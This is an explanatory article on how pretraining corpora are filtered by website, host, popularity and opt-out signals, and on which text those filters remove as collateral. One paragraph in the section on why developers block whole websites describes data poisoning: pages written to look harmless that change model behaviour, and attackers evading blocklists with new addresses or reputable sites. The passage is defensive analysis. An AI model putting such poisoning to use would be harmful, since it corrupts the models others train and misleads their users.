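# Collateral exclusion when pretraining corpora are filtered by source or author reputation

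## How text is chosen for pretraining, and where reputation enters

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when it learns to predict the words in a very large collection of documents called the corpus. Most of those documents are web pages. Developers discard spam, duplicates, pornography and pages with hardly any prose, and they often discard text because of the website it comes from.

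Such rules also cause collateral exclusion, the removal of text that the filter's purpose gave no reason to remove. A list of pornographic websites may include a site with advice on sexual health, and a program that favours encyclopedic prose may reject a sound explanation in dialect. Collateral exclusion can affect some communities more than others, because they write on the sites, or in the kind of language, that a given rule filters out.

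### From the crawl to the corpus

A hobbyist might use a free blogging platform to publish a post about repairing old radios. The post enters the selection process when a crawler, a program that follows links and saves pages, stores a copy. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies.

What happens next varies, but *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) documents one pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline first checks only the page's address, and drops the page if the website is on a list of 4.6 million banned domains or if the address contains certain words. The radio post could be dropped at this step regardless of its content. Penedo and colleagues found popular blogging platforms on the commonly used lists and had to remove them by hand.

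If the post survives, an extraction program removes the menus, advertisements and footers. A second program then identifies the language, and the pipeline drops pages that are not in English or have no clear language. After these steps 48% of the original documents remain, and language identification accounts for most of the loss. Simple quality rules on length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words then reduce the share to 23%. Deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical text, halves what is left, so roughly a tenth of the crawl reaches the corpus.

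Penedo and colleagues deliberately stopped there. Apart from the language identifier, they avoided filters based on machine learning because they feared adding bias. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar concern and limits classifiers to cases that simple rules could not handle. Other pipelines use more machine learning. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a website filter, language identification, quality rules and deduplication much like RefinedWeb's, plus a classifier for content that the developers' policy prohibits and two more filters built from existing language models. Many pipelines also use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for insults, hate or obscenity.

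Simple rules can also favour some kinds of text over others. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus drawn from 245 billion web pages, of which 97 billion remained after the developers removed exact copies. They then tested the standard quality rules, first written for an earlier corpus called MassiveWeb, on the mathematics, code and science pages they had chosen to keep. In each field, the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens, the word fragments in which developers count text. Pages full of formulas presumably do badly on a test that counts symbols per word. The rules apply to individual documents and don't consider reputation, but the result is a rare direct estimate of collateral exclusion because the developers had already selected these pages as worth keeping.

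The last step sets how often each kind of text appears in training, so a community's text can pass every filter and still make up a smaller share of the training run than of the available text. Developers repeat what they value and use only part of the rest. During Beam's pretraining, the average token of code appeared 2.32 times and the average token of non-English web text 0.71 times, so more than a quarter of the non-English web text was never used. That text made up about 12% of the distinct tokens available and 5% of the tokens in the training run.

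### What a filter judges, and what counts as reputation

A judgement on a document is based on the page's own text, so a mistake affects only that page. A judgement on a source covers a whole website, forum, publication or code repository, including pages that nobody has examined. If a blogging platform is blocked, for example, a post there about radio is removed along with everything else. A judgement on an author covers everything by one person, organisation or account. An audit that measures the error rate for single pages therefore can't show how much good text a ban on the whole site would remove.

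Developers may apply several kinds of filter to the same text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes website lists that remove certain sources entirely. The model's developers also sorted the Russian text into 200 clusters by topic and dropped those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This second filter applies to documents regardless of reputation, so it removes even a careful page of history, whoever published it.

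Reputation takes three main forms, and the simplest is a list compiled by people. *From Data to Device* (2026), which presents a German-first model called ELMOD, uses UT1, a public blocklist of websites. Some of UT1's categories, such as malware and phishing, are fairly easy to define, but fake news is not. Lists can also be used to select sites for inclusion. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) recount in *What Are They Filtering Out?* that researchers held workshops where language specialists chose websites to crawl for the multilingual model BLOOM.

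Popularity can be used instead of such a list. The OpenWebText corpus consists of pages linked on the forum Reddit, where each link had at least three upvotes. Reddit's users had in effect judged the pages, so nobody on the project had to.

Reputation enters less directly when text is chosen for its resemblance to trusted text. A quality classifier is a model that scores text by how closely it resembles examples its builders chose as good. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, those examples came from Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText. The classifier scores one document at a time, but its standard of quality comes from reputable sources and, in this case, partly from Reddit votes. Style alone can change the result. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reversed one quality classifier's decision for about 7% of documents by reformatting them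 to look like Wikipedia.

### Eight strategies in 55 technical reports

To find out which methods developers use against harmful text, Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed the technical reports in which developers describe their models. They took models from six public leaderboards, then followed the reports' references on filtering. They give the total as 55, although the two steps yielded 47 and 13. They group the methods into eight strategies.

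| Strategy | How it works | What it judges | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Uses only collections that researchers trust, such as Wikipedia | Source | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Document seeding | Picks pages by a rule such as Reddit upvotes | Usually a document | GPT-3, MPT-7B |
| Quality-based | Keeps pages that resemble trusted text | Document | GPT-3, GLaM |
| Toxicity classifier | Removes text that scores as harmful | Document or sentence | Qwen, OLMo |
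| Rule-based | Applies word blocklists or other simple rules | Document or sentence | T5, Gemma |
| Website blocklist | Removes every page from listed websites | Source | Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose websites or label text | Source or single text | BLOOM, LaMDA |
| Safety policy | Follows the developer's own policy | Often unclear | Gemini, Llama 3 |

Two of the survey's strategies, relying on authoritative sources and using website blocklists, always involve judging sources. Human selection does too when people choose websites, as they did for BLOOM, but not when they label texts. None of the strategies involves judging authors. The survey understates how common website filtering is. It lists only Falcon, which was trained on RefinedWeb, under website blocklists, but the 2026 reports on ELMOD, JoyAI-LLM Flash and TildeOpen all describe website filters.

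The survey lists ten more models with no mention of a strategy, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. (Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adaptations of other developers' pretrained models, so their missing entries mean little.) Stranisci and Hardmeier read this as part of a decline. In their account, early developers mostly ignored harmful text. A period of open experiment followed and produced corpora such as C4, which is available in both filtered and unfiltered form. More recent reports tend to give general assurances. Google's Gemma report, for example, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" but gives no method that an outsider could repeat. The survey gives no count by year, so the case for a decline rests on Stranisci and Hardmeier's reading of the reports.

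### Disclosure in 2026

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, found a similar pattern when they scored 41 openly available models or groups of models on 24 requirements for documenting pretraining. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed level in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while Mistral's rose from 1 to 3 with Ministral 3. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the proportion of text from each. Later Llama reports give no equivalent breakdown, although the Llama 3.1 report explains its processing better than its predecessor did. Only two of the 41 entries met the requirement on the mix of languages in the corpus, which is among the first things an auditor of uneven removal would want to know.

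Companies with closed models are no more transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard, gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of that fall. Stanford CRFM's pages on the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list data acquisition and data properties as persistent areas of weakness.

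The European Union's AI Act has led to more documents about training data, but so far not much more detail. It requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five summaries in January. By December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80, and another 46 models apparently lacked one. The lab grades the summaries for transparency, giving a C+ to the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a D+ to the one for DeepSeek-V4, and an A to the one for the Swiss public model Apertus.

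According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the official template requires providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, with a lower requirement for small firms. But AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that in August no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. Even a complete summary would not identify the pages that a filter later dropped. Similarly, the law firm Goodwin (2026) found no information about individual datasets in OpenAI's and Anthropic's first statements under California's disclosure law.

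The 2026 reports generally do not disclose more. Beam's report, however, does disclose more about filtering, including page counts, a test of rejected rules, and weights for each kind of text. It is less exact about where its text comes from, describing its web data as "a mixture of third-party providers and a high-value subset of Common Crawl."

### Measuring what a group loses

Since outsiders rarely see a developer's pipeline at work, an auditor usually has to run a filter, or a copy of one, over text of known origin and count what disappears. The removal rate is the share of a group's documents that the filter takes out. The retention ratio is the group's share of the corpus after filtering divided by its share before. If a group starts with share s, and the filter removes a fraction g of its documents and a fraction r of all documents, the new share is s(1 − g)/(1 − r). Dividing by s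 gives:

retention ratio = (1 − the group's removal rate) / (1 − the overall removal rate)

A value below 1 means that the group has lost ground to everyone else.

Suppose a crawl holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 100,000, or 10%, come from one community. A filter removes 28,000 of these and 72,000 of the other 900,000, so the removal rate is 28% for the community and 10% overall. The retention ratio, which is the community's retention rate divided by the overall rate, is 0.72/0.90 = 0.8. The community's share of the remaining 900,000 documents is 8%, a fifth lower than before, even though 72% of its text survived. The ratio doesn't measure how much text is lost in total. If a filter removes 90% of every group's text, every ratio is 1, but a model has only 10,000 documents from which to learn the community's usage.

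Neither measure separates mistakes from proper removals. If 8,000 of the 28,000 removed documents were spam, and spam was the filter's target, the collateral exclusion is 20,000 documents. If all 28,000 were spam, there is no collateral exclusion, but the ratio is still 0.8. Someone has to read the removed text, or a sample of it, to tell these cases apart. That reading also yields the false positive rate, the share of acceptable documents that a filter wrongly flags. In the first case, if the filter missed no spam, the rate is 20,000 of the 92,000 acceptable documents, or about 22%.

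An audit's results also depend on whether it counts text by a group or text about it. A post on car repair written in African American English is text by a member of a group, even if it never mentions the group, while an outsider's article on Black history is text about the group. A filter sensitive to dialect could remove the post and keep the article, and a word blocklist could do the opposite. When Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters themselves, they counted the people named in the removed text, so those results concern text about groups.

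They treat underrepresentation as a harm in itself, so any fall in a group's share of the corpus counts as damage. Whether anyone is worse off is a separate question that needs its own evidence. The answer depends on what the finished model does, such as whether it misreads the group's language, and on which text was removed, since removing abuse about a group also lowers the group's share. Some writers would also rather be left out, and one purpose of the European summaries is to help rightsholders find out whether developers have used their work.

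## Excluding whole websites by blocklist, rating or threshold

Penedo and colleagues published details of how they built and tested the URL filter at the start of RefinedWeb's pipeline. These details show how a filter can drop a harmless website without anyone noticing.

### RefinedWeb's 4.6 million addresses

Their list is UT1, the public blocklist that ELMOD's developers also used. It began as a blocklist for universities, and its maintainers update it regularly. Penedo and colleagues took ten of its categories, which they considered likely to hold adult or malicious content, spam, or text without much structure. Adult sites make up about 99% of the entries. Phishing and malware sites account for 42,445 more and dating sites for 3,829. The other categories, which include gambling, file hosting, hate and racism, and online chat, are smaller. Some of these only loosely match the kinds of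 content the filter is meant to remove. A university might block a chat site to keep students from wasting time, but the conversations there may be ordinary text.

To test the list, Penedo and colleagues ran it over a sample of 832 million pages. It matched 6.04 million of them, or 0.73%, with between one and 79,000 matches per address. They then inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and found the blogging platforms that they took off the list, along with harmless news sites about popular culture. They found fewer than 100 such errors, but each site had thousands of pages, so together they made up a significant part of what the list had removed.

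This check protects the corpus much better than it protects individual websites. At most 1,510 addresses could have had more than 4,000 matches each (6.04 million divided by 4,000), which is about one in 3,000 of the addresses on the list. Suppose a village history society has 300 pages in the crawl and ended up on UT1 because spammers once took over its address. Removing the site doesn't noticeably shrink the corpus, so nobody looks into it, and all 300 pages stay out. Penedo and colleagues report no sample of the smaller entries, so we can't tell from their trial how often this happens. The error rate may well be lower among small sites than large ones, because a platform with millions of pages can get onto a list for a few bad ones, whereas a small site on a list of adult websites is probably an adult website.

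A second rule scores the words in the address itself. Some words trigger removal even inside a longer string, and others only when they stand alone. A third group, which includes "sex" and "webcam", triggers removal only when two of its words occur together, which helps keep medical and legal pages in the corpus. The rule removes the whole website if the offending words are in the domain name, but may remove only a single page if they come later in the address.

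RefinedWeb also leaves out Wikipedia, GitHub, Reddit and several other well-known sites to avoid duplicates, because Penedo and colleagues expected developers to combine it with separate collections of text from these sites. So an auditor who finds a source missing from a corpus can't assume that anyone thought badly of the source.

### The same list in 2026

UT1 is still in use. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that rejects every page whose domain appears in any UT1 category, and it lists no exceptions for this step. In a run over 10,000 files from a 2025 crawl, the step removed 12,057 documents containing 16.75 million of the 424.9 billion input tokens, or about 0.004%. The paper prints 0.26%, which doesn't agree with its counts. Either figure is well below the 0.73% of pages that UT1 matched in RefinedWeb's trial. The two teams used different crawls and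 may have matched addresses differently, so the difference isn't evidence that the list has become more lenient.

FLUX excludes whole websites by blocklist, but Gowtham and colleagues prefer to cut bad lines out of a page and keep the rest, because rejecting the page also throws away the good text around those lines. In one comparison, they dropped a word blocklist that had rejected whole documents and added more rules for removing single lines. The corpus grew from 21.0 to 27.2 billion tokens, and a small test model's average benchmark score rose from 44.68 to 45.45. The same reasoning seems to apply more strongly to a website, which usually holds more good text than a page does. But all four versions of the pipeline they compared include the website blocklist, so their experiment doesn't measure the effect of blocking whole websites.

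### Blocking a host for a share of its pages

A fixed list covers only the sites that its maintainers know about. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, suspected that UT1 missed too many Japanese sites, so they extended it with rules that could find new ones. They blocked a host (the part of a web address that names the site or one of its subdivisions) if more than 0.5% of its pages contained an expression from a list of harmful terms they had compiled by hand. They also blocked any host where more than 0.1% of the pages named a dating site.

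The paper calls these figures percentages but writes them as fractions, as it does for its other thresholds, so the limits are 0.5% and 0.1%, or one page in 200 and one in 1,000. A host with 10,000 pages loses all of them once 51 contain a listed expression, and a host with fewer than 200 pages loses all of them if even one does. The rule checks only whether a page contains a listed expression, so a news report on a crime or a page of advice for victims can count against its host.

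Okazaki and colleagues knew this. They adjusted the thresholds by hand to catch as many harmful sites as possible at the expense of precision, because they wanted to reduce harmful behaviour in the trained models. They accept in a footnote that the blocklist therefore includes "a lot of non-harmful websites", a source-level collateral exclusion that few developers admit so plainly.

It is harder to tell how much harmless text they lost. Host filtering reduced the corpus from 185.8 to 173.4 million pages, a fall of 6.7%, and the number of characters fell by 11.5%, so the removed pages were longer than average. Those totals include Wikipedia, which the team planned to add from a separate copy, and everything on 5ch.net, a large Japanese forum. The paper explains why Wikipedia was removed but not why 5ch.net was. Without a breakdown by host, nobody can tell how much of the removed text came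 from the forum or from harmless sites, and how much from the sites the rule was meant to catch.

### China's five percent rule

China's national safety requirements for generative AI services include a threshold for sources. It appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China included a revised version in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025.

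The rule applies twice. A developer must assess a random sample of a source before collecting from it, and may not collect anything if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, the developer samples each source again, and if the share is above 5%, "data from that source shall not be used as training data." If the share is below the limit, the developer keeps the source and filters out the bad content. A website with 6% of such content is therefore excluded entirely, including the other 94%.

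The 2024 document already had both stages and the same limit. The 2025 standard adds that developers must check random samples, and may do so by hand, by keyword or with a classifier. It also defines a source as "a domain name, a data provider, an open-source training dataset, or the like." Under this definition, a developer who treats a public dataset as one source would have to discard text from perhaps millions of websites because of a minority of them, while one who assesses it domain by domain could keep most of it. Checking by keyword adds a further risk, since a word blocklist's mistakes about single pages can then determine whether an entire domain is excluded.

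The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy content, including pornography, the promotion of terrorism and several kinds of discrimination, but also harm to the national image, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy. A foreign newspaper that often criticises the Chinese government could plausibly exceed the 5% threshold because of its politics pages, which would exclude its science and sports reporting too. The 2024 document also barred any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The 2025 standard's clauses on data sources don't repeat that ban.

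It is uncertain how strictly developers follow these rules. Under the standard, assessors should review at least a tenth of a developer's records on its sources, but the sample from each source has no minimum size. The standard's translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

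### Why developers judge whole websites

Despite these losses, pipelines filter by website partly because looking up an address takes almost no computing, while judging every page on its own text takes more. Gowtham and colleagues needed 30 minutes to score 100 billion tokens with a very simple classifier and 1,290 minutes with a small neural network. But UT1 saved little computing in either pipeline, because it removed less than 1% of the pages and left nearly all the text for the later, more demanding steps.

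A better reason is that Penedo and colleagues feared classifiers would introduce bias. Earlier research had found that classifiers remove too much text from minorities, and that word blocklists remove legal and medical pages. A website blocklist doesn't depend on how anyone writes. If a website isn't listed, its posts are kept whether they are in African American English or standard English. Bias can still come from the people who compile the list and from differences in who writes on which sites.

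Some harms don't show in the text of a page. A phishing site may copy a bank's website word for word, and malware is in a page's code or its downloads. A spam network can publish thousands of pages that each read well enough to pass a page filter. Okazaki and colleagues turned to filtering by host partly because they still found unwanted material after filtering by page.

Deliberate poisoning, in which somebody plants text to change how a model behaves, is a similar case. The attacker can write each page to look harmless, and the attack may be visible only in the pattern across a site. Excluding the whole site removes all of these pages, including those that nobody has recognised. However, a blocklist only helps against sites that someone has already caught. An attacker can register a new address or post on a reputable site that accepts public contributions, and blocking the reputable site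 would also remove a lot of honest writing.

These arguments are strongest for sites with hardly any legitimate content. They justify blocking a phishing site much better than blocking a forum or blogging platform, where many authors share one address.

### News ratings

News outlets are a difficult case because an unreliable outlet may publish many accurate articles. Organisations such as Media Bias/Fact Check rate outlets by hand for political leaning and factual accuracy. A developer could turn such ratings into a website blocklist by choosing a cutoff, which would divide outlets into listed and unlisted, as UT1's fake news category does. Blocking a low-rated outlet would remove its weather reports and local sports results along with its false stories.

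Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, point out two further limits of these ratings, which rest on human judgement and cover mainly English-language outlets. A developer would therefore have to decide whether to keep unrated outlets. Keeping them would leave most of the world's press unchecked, while dropping them would exclude small and foreign publishers merely because the raters hadn't assessed them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the ratings to study which outlets were refusing to supply training text, not to filter a corpus.

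### Websites that withdraw

A website's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers not to visit some or all of the site. The file is only a request, but the law increasingly backs it. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect machine-readable opt-outs, and the Chinese standard forbids collecting pages that robots.txt disallows.

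Excluding text because its writer refused its use isn't collateral exclusion. But the refusal often comes from somebody else, such as a publisher, a forum's operator or a hosting company. Even if every refusal is genuine, the remaining text may be quite different from the original corpus.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 news sites rated highly for accuracy and credibility with 710 that Media Bias/Fact Check considers sources of misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Most of the gap opened after September 2023. Archived copies show that the reputable share rose from 23% that month to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025, while the misinformation share rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

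For many corpora, the most important crawler is Common Crawl's CCBot. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked it. If all the sites held equal amounts of text and CCBot obeyed every robots.txt file, these blocks would reduce the ratio of reputable to misinformation text in new crawls by nearly half.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found a similar pattern among 3,668 rated outlets when they counted those that fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training data. They also broke the pattern down by political leaning.

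| Rating by Media Bias/Fact Check | Outlets that block GPTBot |
|---|---|
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |

Popularity explains some of this, since popular sites of every kind block crawlers more often. About a quarter of the thousand most visited websites block GPTBot, compared with a tenth of the top million. But Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable and misinformation sites still had different crawler restrictions outside the most popular 10,000 or so.

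Robots.txt may also overstate the difference in what developers can get. Some sites refuse to serve pages to crawlers that identify themselves, whatever their robots.txt file says. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. Under another Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Licences also affect access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, admitted OpenAI's crawlers and blocked those of its rivals. The same newspaper can therefore be present in one company's corpus and missing from another's.

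### What withdrawal does to a corpus

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for the effect in FineWeb, a public English corpus made from Common Crawl. Outlets with high factual accuracy supplied 0.46% of its tokens in a 2020 release and 0.26% in a 2025 release. Over the same period, the share of text from hyperpartisan websites rose from 27.7% to 31.0% by one measure, although the paper gives different figures elsewhere. These changes are consistent with careful outlets leaving, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that the opt-outs caused them, and the web changed a great deal in those five years. They also tested whether the corpus had become less educational, but the share that an automatic grader rated as educational grew from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

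A website's refusal to be crawled normally affects only future crawls. For the Swiss model Apertus, *Apertus* (2025) also removed a website's text from all earlier crawls if the site now blocked at least one crawler on a list. This respects owners who had no chance to object before AI crawlers existed, but a public model also loses the text of sites that object to only one company. The policy removed more tokens in English than in the other languages. As an indication of how much text such a policy can affect, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, came from pages that their domains had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025.

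Losing this text may do little damage to a model's general abilities. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compares models trained with and without text whose publishers had opted out, and reports minimal gaps in performance. The models trained without it memorised less copyrighted text but also acquired less of the knowledge that text contained. A model can therefore have a good average benchmark score and still be less useful to people who ask about subjects the missing publishers covered.

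### Opt-outs that nobody chose

The studies of news sites concern publishers with lawyers and technical staff. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) also included ordinary websites, checking 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Few sites opted out, from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Sites on a list of the world's most popular opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

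Many of the owners had probably never decided to opt out. Default settings at website platforms and hosting companies produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. The largest effect came from Shoptet, a company that runs online shops. Its default setting adds a notice against AI training on a shop's pages, and around 60% of its Czech and Slovak shops carried that notice. Without this default, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. On platforms where owners have to turn on the opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% had done so.

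Most of the text in Shoptet's case is presumably product descriptions, so the loss to a model may be small. Its notice also states a preference about training without blocking any crawler by name, so a developer who checks only for blocked crawlers would miss it. But a blogging platform could adopt the same default and withdraw the text of thousands of writers at once, which in a smaller language could be a noticeable part of what is available. A platform that sets no default leaves its writers' text open to crawlers, also without asking them. Lawenda notes that it is still legally unsettled whether a default counts as the rights holder's decision.

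## Links, upvotes and stars as measures of reputation

Popularity rules exclude a site or page until enough people have linked to it, voted for it or starred it. Unlike a website blocklist, which removes sites that somebody has objected to, such a rule can exclude a site that nobody has found fault with. It also produces no list of excluded sites for an auditor to check.

### How Common Crawl ranks websites

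Popularity shapes a corpus before any developer starts filtering, because Common Crawl has addresses for far more pages than it can save. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report that draws on interviews with Common Crawl's staff, put its database at about 25 billion addresses in August 2023, when each crawl saved three to five billion pages. Common Crawl reports that its August 2026 crawl saved 2.14 billion.

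The crawler chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a score for how few links separate a website from the rest of the web. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula for a website v:

H(v) = the sum of 1/d(v, u) over all other websites u

Here d(v, u) is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site that links directly to v adds 1 to v's score, a site two links away adds 1/2, a site three links away adds 1/3, and so on.

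If 50 small websites about lace-making all link to one another and no other site links to them, each scores 49. If a national newspaper with links from a million sites then links to one of them, that site's score rises by about 500,000, because the million sites are now two links away. The other 49 scores rise by about 333,000 each, although nothing on the lace sites has changed. Burns (2026), in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data*, similarly advises marketers that one link from a site deep in the web's core could do more than dozens from isolated sites.

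Common Crawl's crawler applies a site's score to all of its pages, so the score rates the source as a whole. A higher score gets more of the site's pages into the crawl, and a score below the threshold can keep out the whole site. Common Crawl adjusts the threshold until the crawl reaches its planned size, and the crawler gives extra points to pages it hasn't fetched for a while. A site with a middling score may appear in one crawl and drop out of the next, though Wikipedia always gets in.

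*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a paper from the Common Crawl Foundation, confirms that Common Crawl still ranks sites this way. However, the crawler's list of starting sites has changed. In October 2024 Common Crawl began collecting addresses of sites in languages other than English. Its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports 67 contributors and more than 4,700 new addresses after nearly a year. That is a small number compared with two billion pages, although each address can lead the crawler to others.

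### What the ranking misses

Baack concluded that the ranking makes the websites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to enter the archive. He inferred this from how the crawler works and didn't count missing sites. The crawler also can't find a community's sites if their links are shared only on Facebook, which blocks Common Crawl. These gaps can affect many models, because at least 30 of the 47 text-generating models that Baack reviewed, released between 2019 and October 2023, used a filtered version of Common Crawl.

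Ostendorff simulated crawlers that could fetch only a tenth of the pages in a 2024 crawl. A crawler that visited the most central websites first reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 for one that visited sites in random order. Many of these endings belong to countries, so a crawl guided by links probably covers fewer countries, though the count can't show which communities within a country are excluded.

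Researchers in Qatar gave Common Crawl a list of 30,000 Arabic domains extracted from its older archives. Native speakers and a language model rated the sites, and 19,001 passed. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) reports finding language data for only 46% of these in the three latest crawls. Low rank may not explain all the gaps, because some sites may have closed and the crawler returns less often to pages that seldom change, as Common Crawl (2026) explains elsewhere.

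Well-established publishers lose text too. Ostendorff estimated that one 2024 crawl left out 58 million pages that would have passed a quality filter, assuming that the unfetched pages on each site resembled the fetched ones. About 62% of these pages were on 6.5% of the websites. Sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of the pages, and news outlets and scholarly repositories dominated among the sites he could classify. Presumably many of these are large sites that reached their page limits. The estimate covers only addresses that Common Crawl had already found, so it can't include a community that nobody links to.

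### Three upvotes on Reddit

OpenWebText is an open copy of WebText, the corpus that OpenAI built for its 2019 model GPT-2 but didn't publish. It is built from Reddit links with at least three upvotes.

The rule selects documents individually, by votes on each link, but the resulting corpus is heavily concentrated by source. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of the 311,000 domains in OpenWebText supply 75% of its documents. Their counts imply an average of about 1,900 documents from each of the top 3,100 or so domains and about six from each of the others. The BBC and the Guardian supply the most, at 1.5% each, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. The top ten domains, most of them British or American news outlets, supply about a tenth of the corpus.

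This concentration doesn't prove that the voting was unfair, because a newspaper publishes far more pages than a hobbyist, and its share of the links posted on Reddit may have been just as large before anyone voted. Gururangan and colleagues had no count of the links that fell short of three votes, so nobody can calculate a retention ratio from their figures.

Reddit's users were an unusual group. In 2016, 71% were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% who called themselves conservative. These figures describe users in general, who may differ from the people who vote. They are a decade old, but they date from around the time users were voting on WebText's links, so they are more relevant to that corpus than current figures would be.

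A fixed vote cutoff also favours large audiences, even if every reader judges fairly. Suppose one reader in a hundred upvotes a good link. If 1,000 people see the link, it has a 99.7% chance of receiving at least three votes, compared with about 8% for an equally good link seen by 100 people. A three-vote cutoff can therefore exclude most of a small forum's best writing.

Popularity also tends to reinforce itself, because people can link to or vote for only what they come across, and they come across popular sites more often. Chatbots may add to this effect, though that is still conjecture. Burns notes that the domains with the highest harmonic centrality are also among those that language models cite most. He thinks the most likely reason is that these domains are genuinely authoritative, and that their overrepresentation in training data may also contribute.

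### Five stars on GitHub

Users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, can give a star to a repository they like, and developers of some earlier corpora had used stars as a sign of quality. Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, tested filtering code by stars for BigCode, an open research collaboration on language models for code.

The baseline dataset was 268 gigabytes of Python, Java and JavaScript, with near-duplicates and files that failed some simple checks already removed. A source filter then kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. This left 83 gigabytes, removing 69% of the data by volume (65% for Python, 67% for Java and 75% for JavaScript). More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars.

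Ben Allal and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on each of the two versions of the corpus, using 118 billion tokens for each model. The main tests were HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and hidden tests check whether it works. In a third test, the model had to restore a missing line of code exactly.

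| Test | Language | Baseline | Five stars or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, solved within 100 attempts | Java | 35% | 30% |
| | JavaScript | 33% | 30% |
| | Python | 36% | 31% |
| MBPP, solved within 100 attempts | Java | 54% | 49% |
| | JavaScript | 64% | 59% |
| | Python | 67% | 63% |
| Missing line restored | Java | 64% | 54% |
| | JavaScript | 61% | 57% |
| | Python | 42% | 37% |

The model trained on starred code did worse in every row, by three to ten percentage points, and solved fewer problems when given only one attempt. It did slightly better at writing short descriptions of Python functions, scoring 18.04 against 17.67 on a measure of overlap with the original descriptions. Ben Allal and colleagues link the higher score to the larger share of Python in the starred corpus.

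The smaller corpus could explain some of the loss. Both models used the same number of training tokens, so the one trained on starred code repeated each file about three times as often. Ben Allal and colleagues argue that quality also mattered, because this model fell behind early in training. They don't report training a third model on a random 83 gigabytes, which would have separated the two explanations.

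Two filters based on properties of individual files worked better than filtering by stars. Removing more near-duplicates raised the scores on both sets of problems by one to four points, and removing files with very few or very many comments raised most scores slightly. The final SantaCoder model was trained on data filtered in both of these ways, but not by stars.

The experiment shows that filtering by a plausible sign of reputation can remove a great deal of useful text. It is weaker evidence about prose, because people star a repository when they find the software useful or interesting, which may have little to do with how instructive each file is. Unstarred student exercises may even resemble the test problems more closely than a famous program does. The experiment also doesn't show who wrote the removed code, so we can't tell whether the filter affected some groups of programmers more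 than others.

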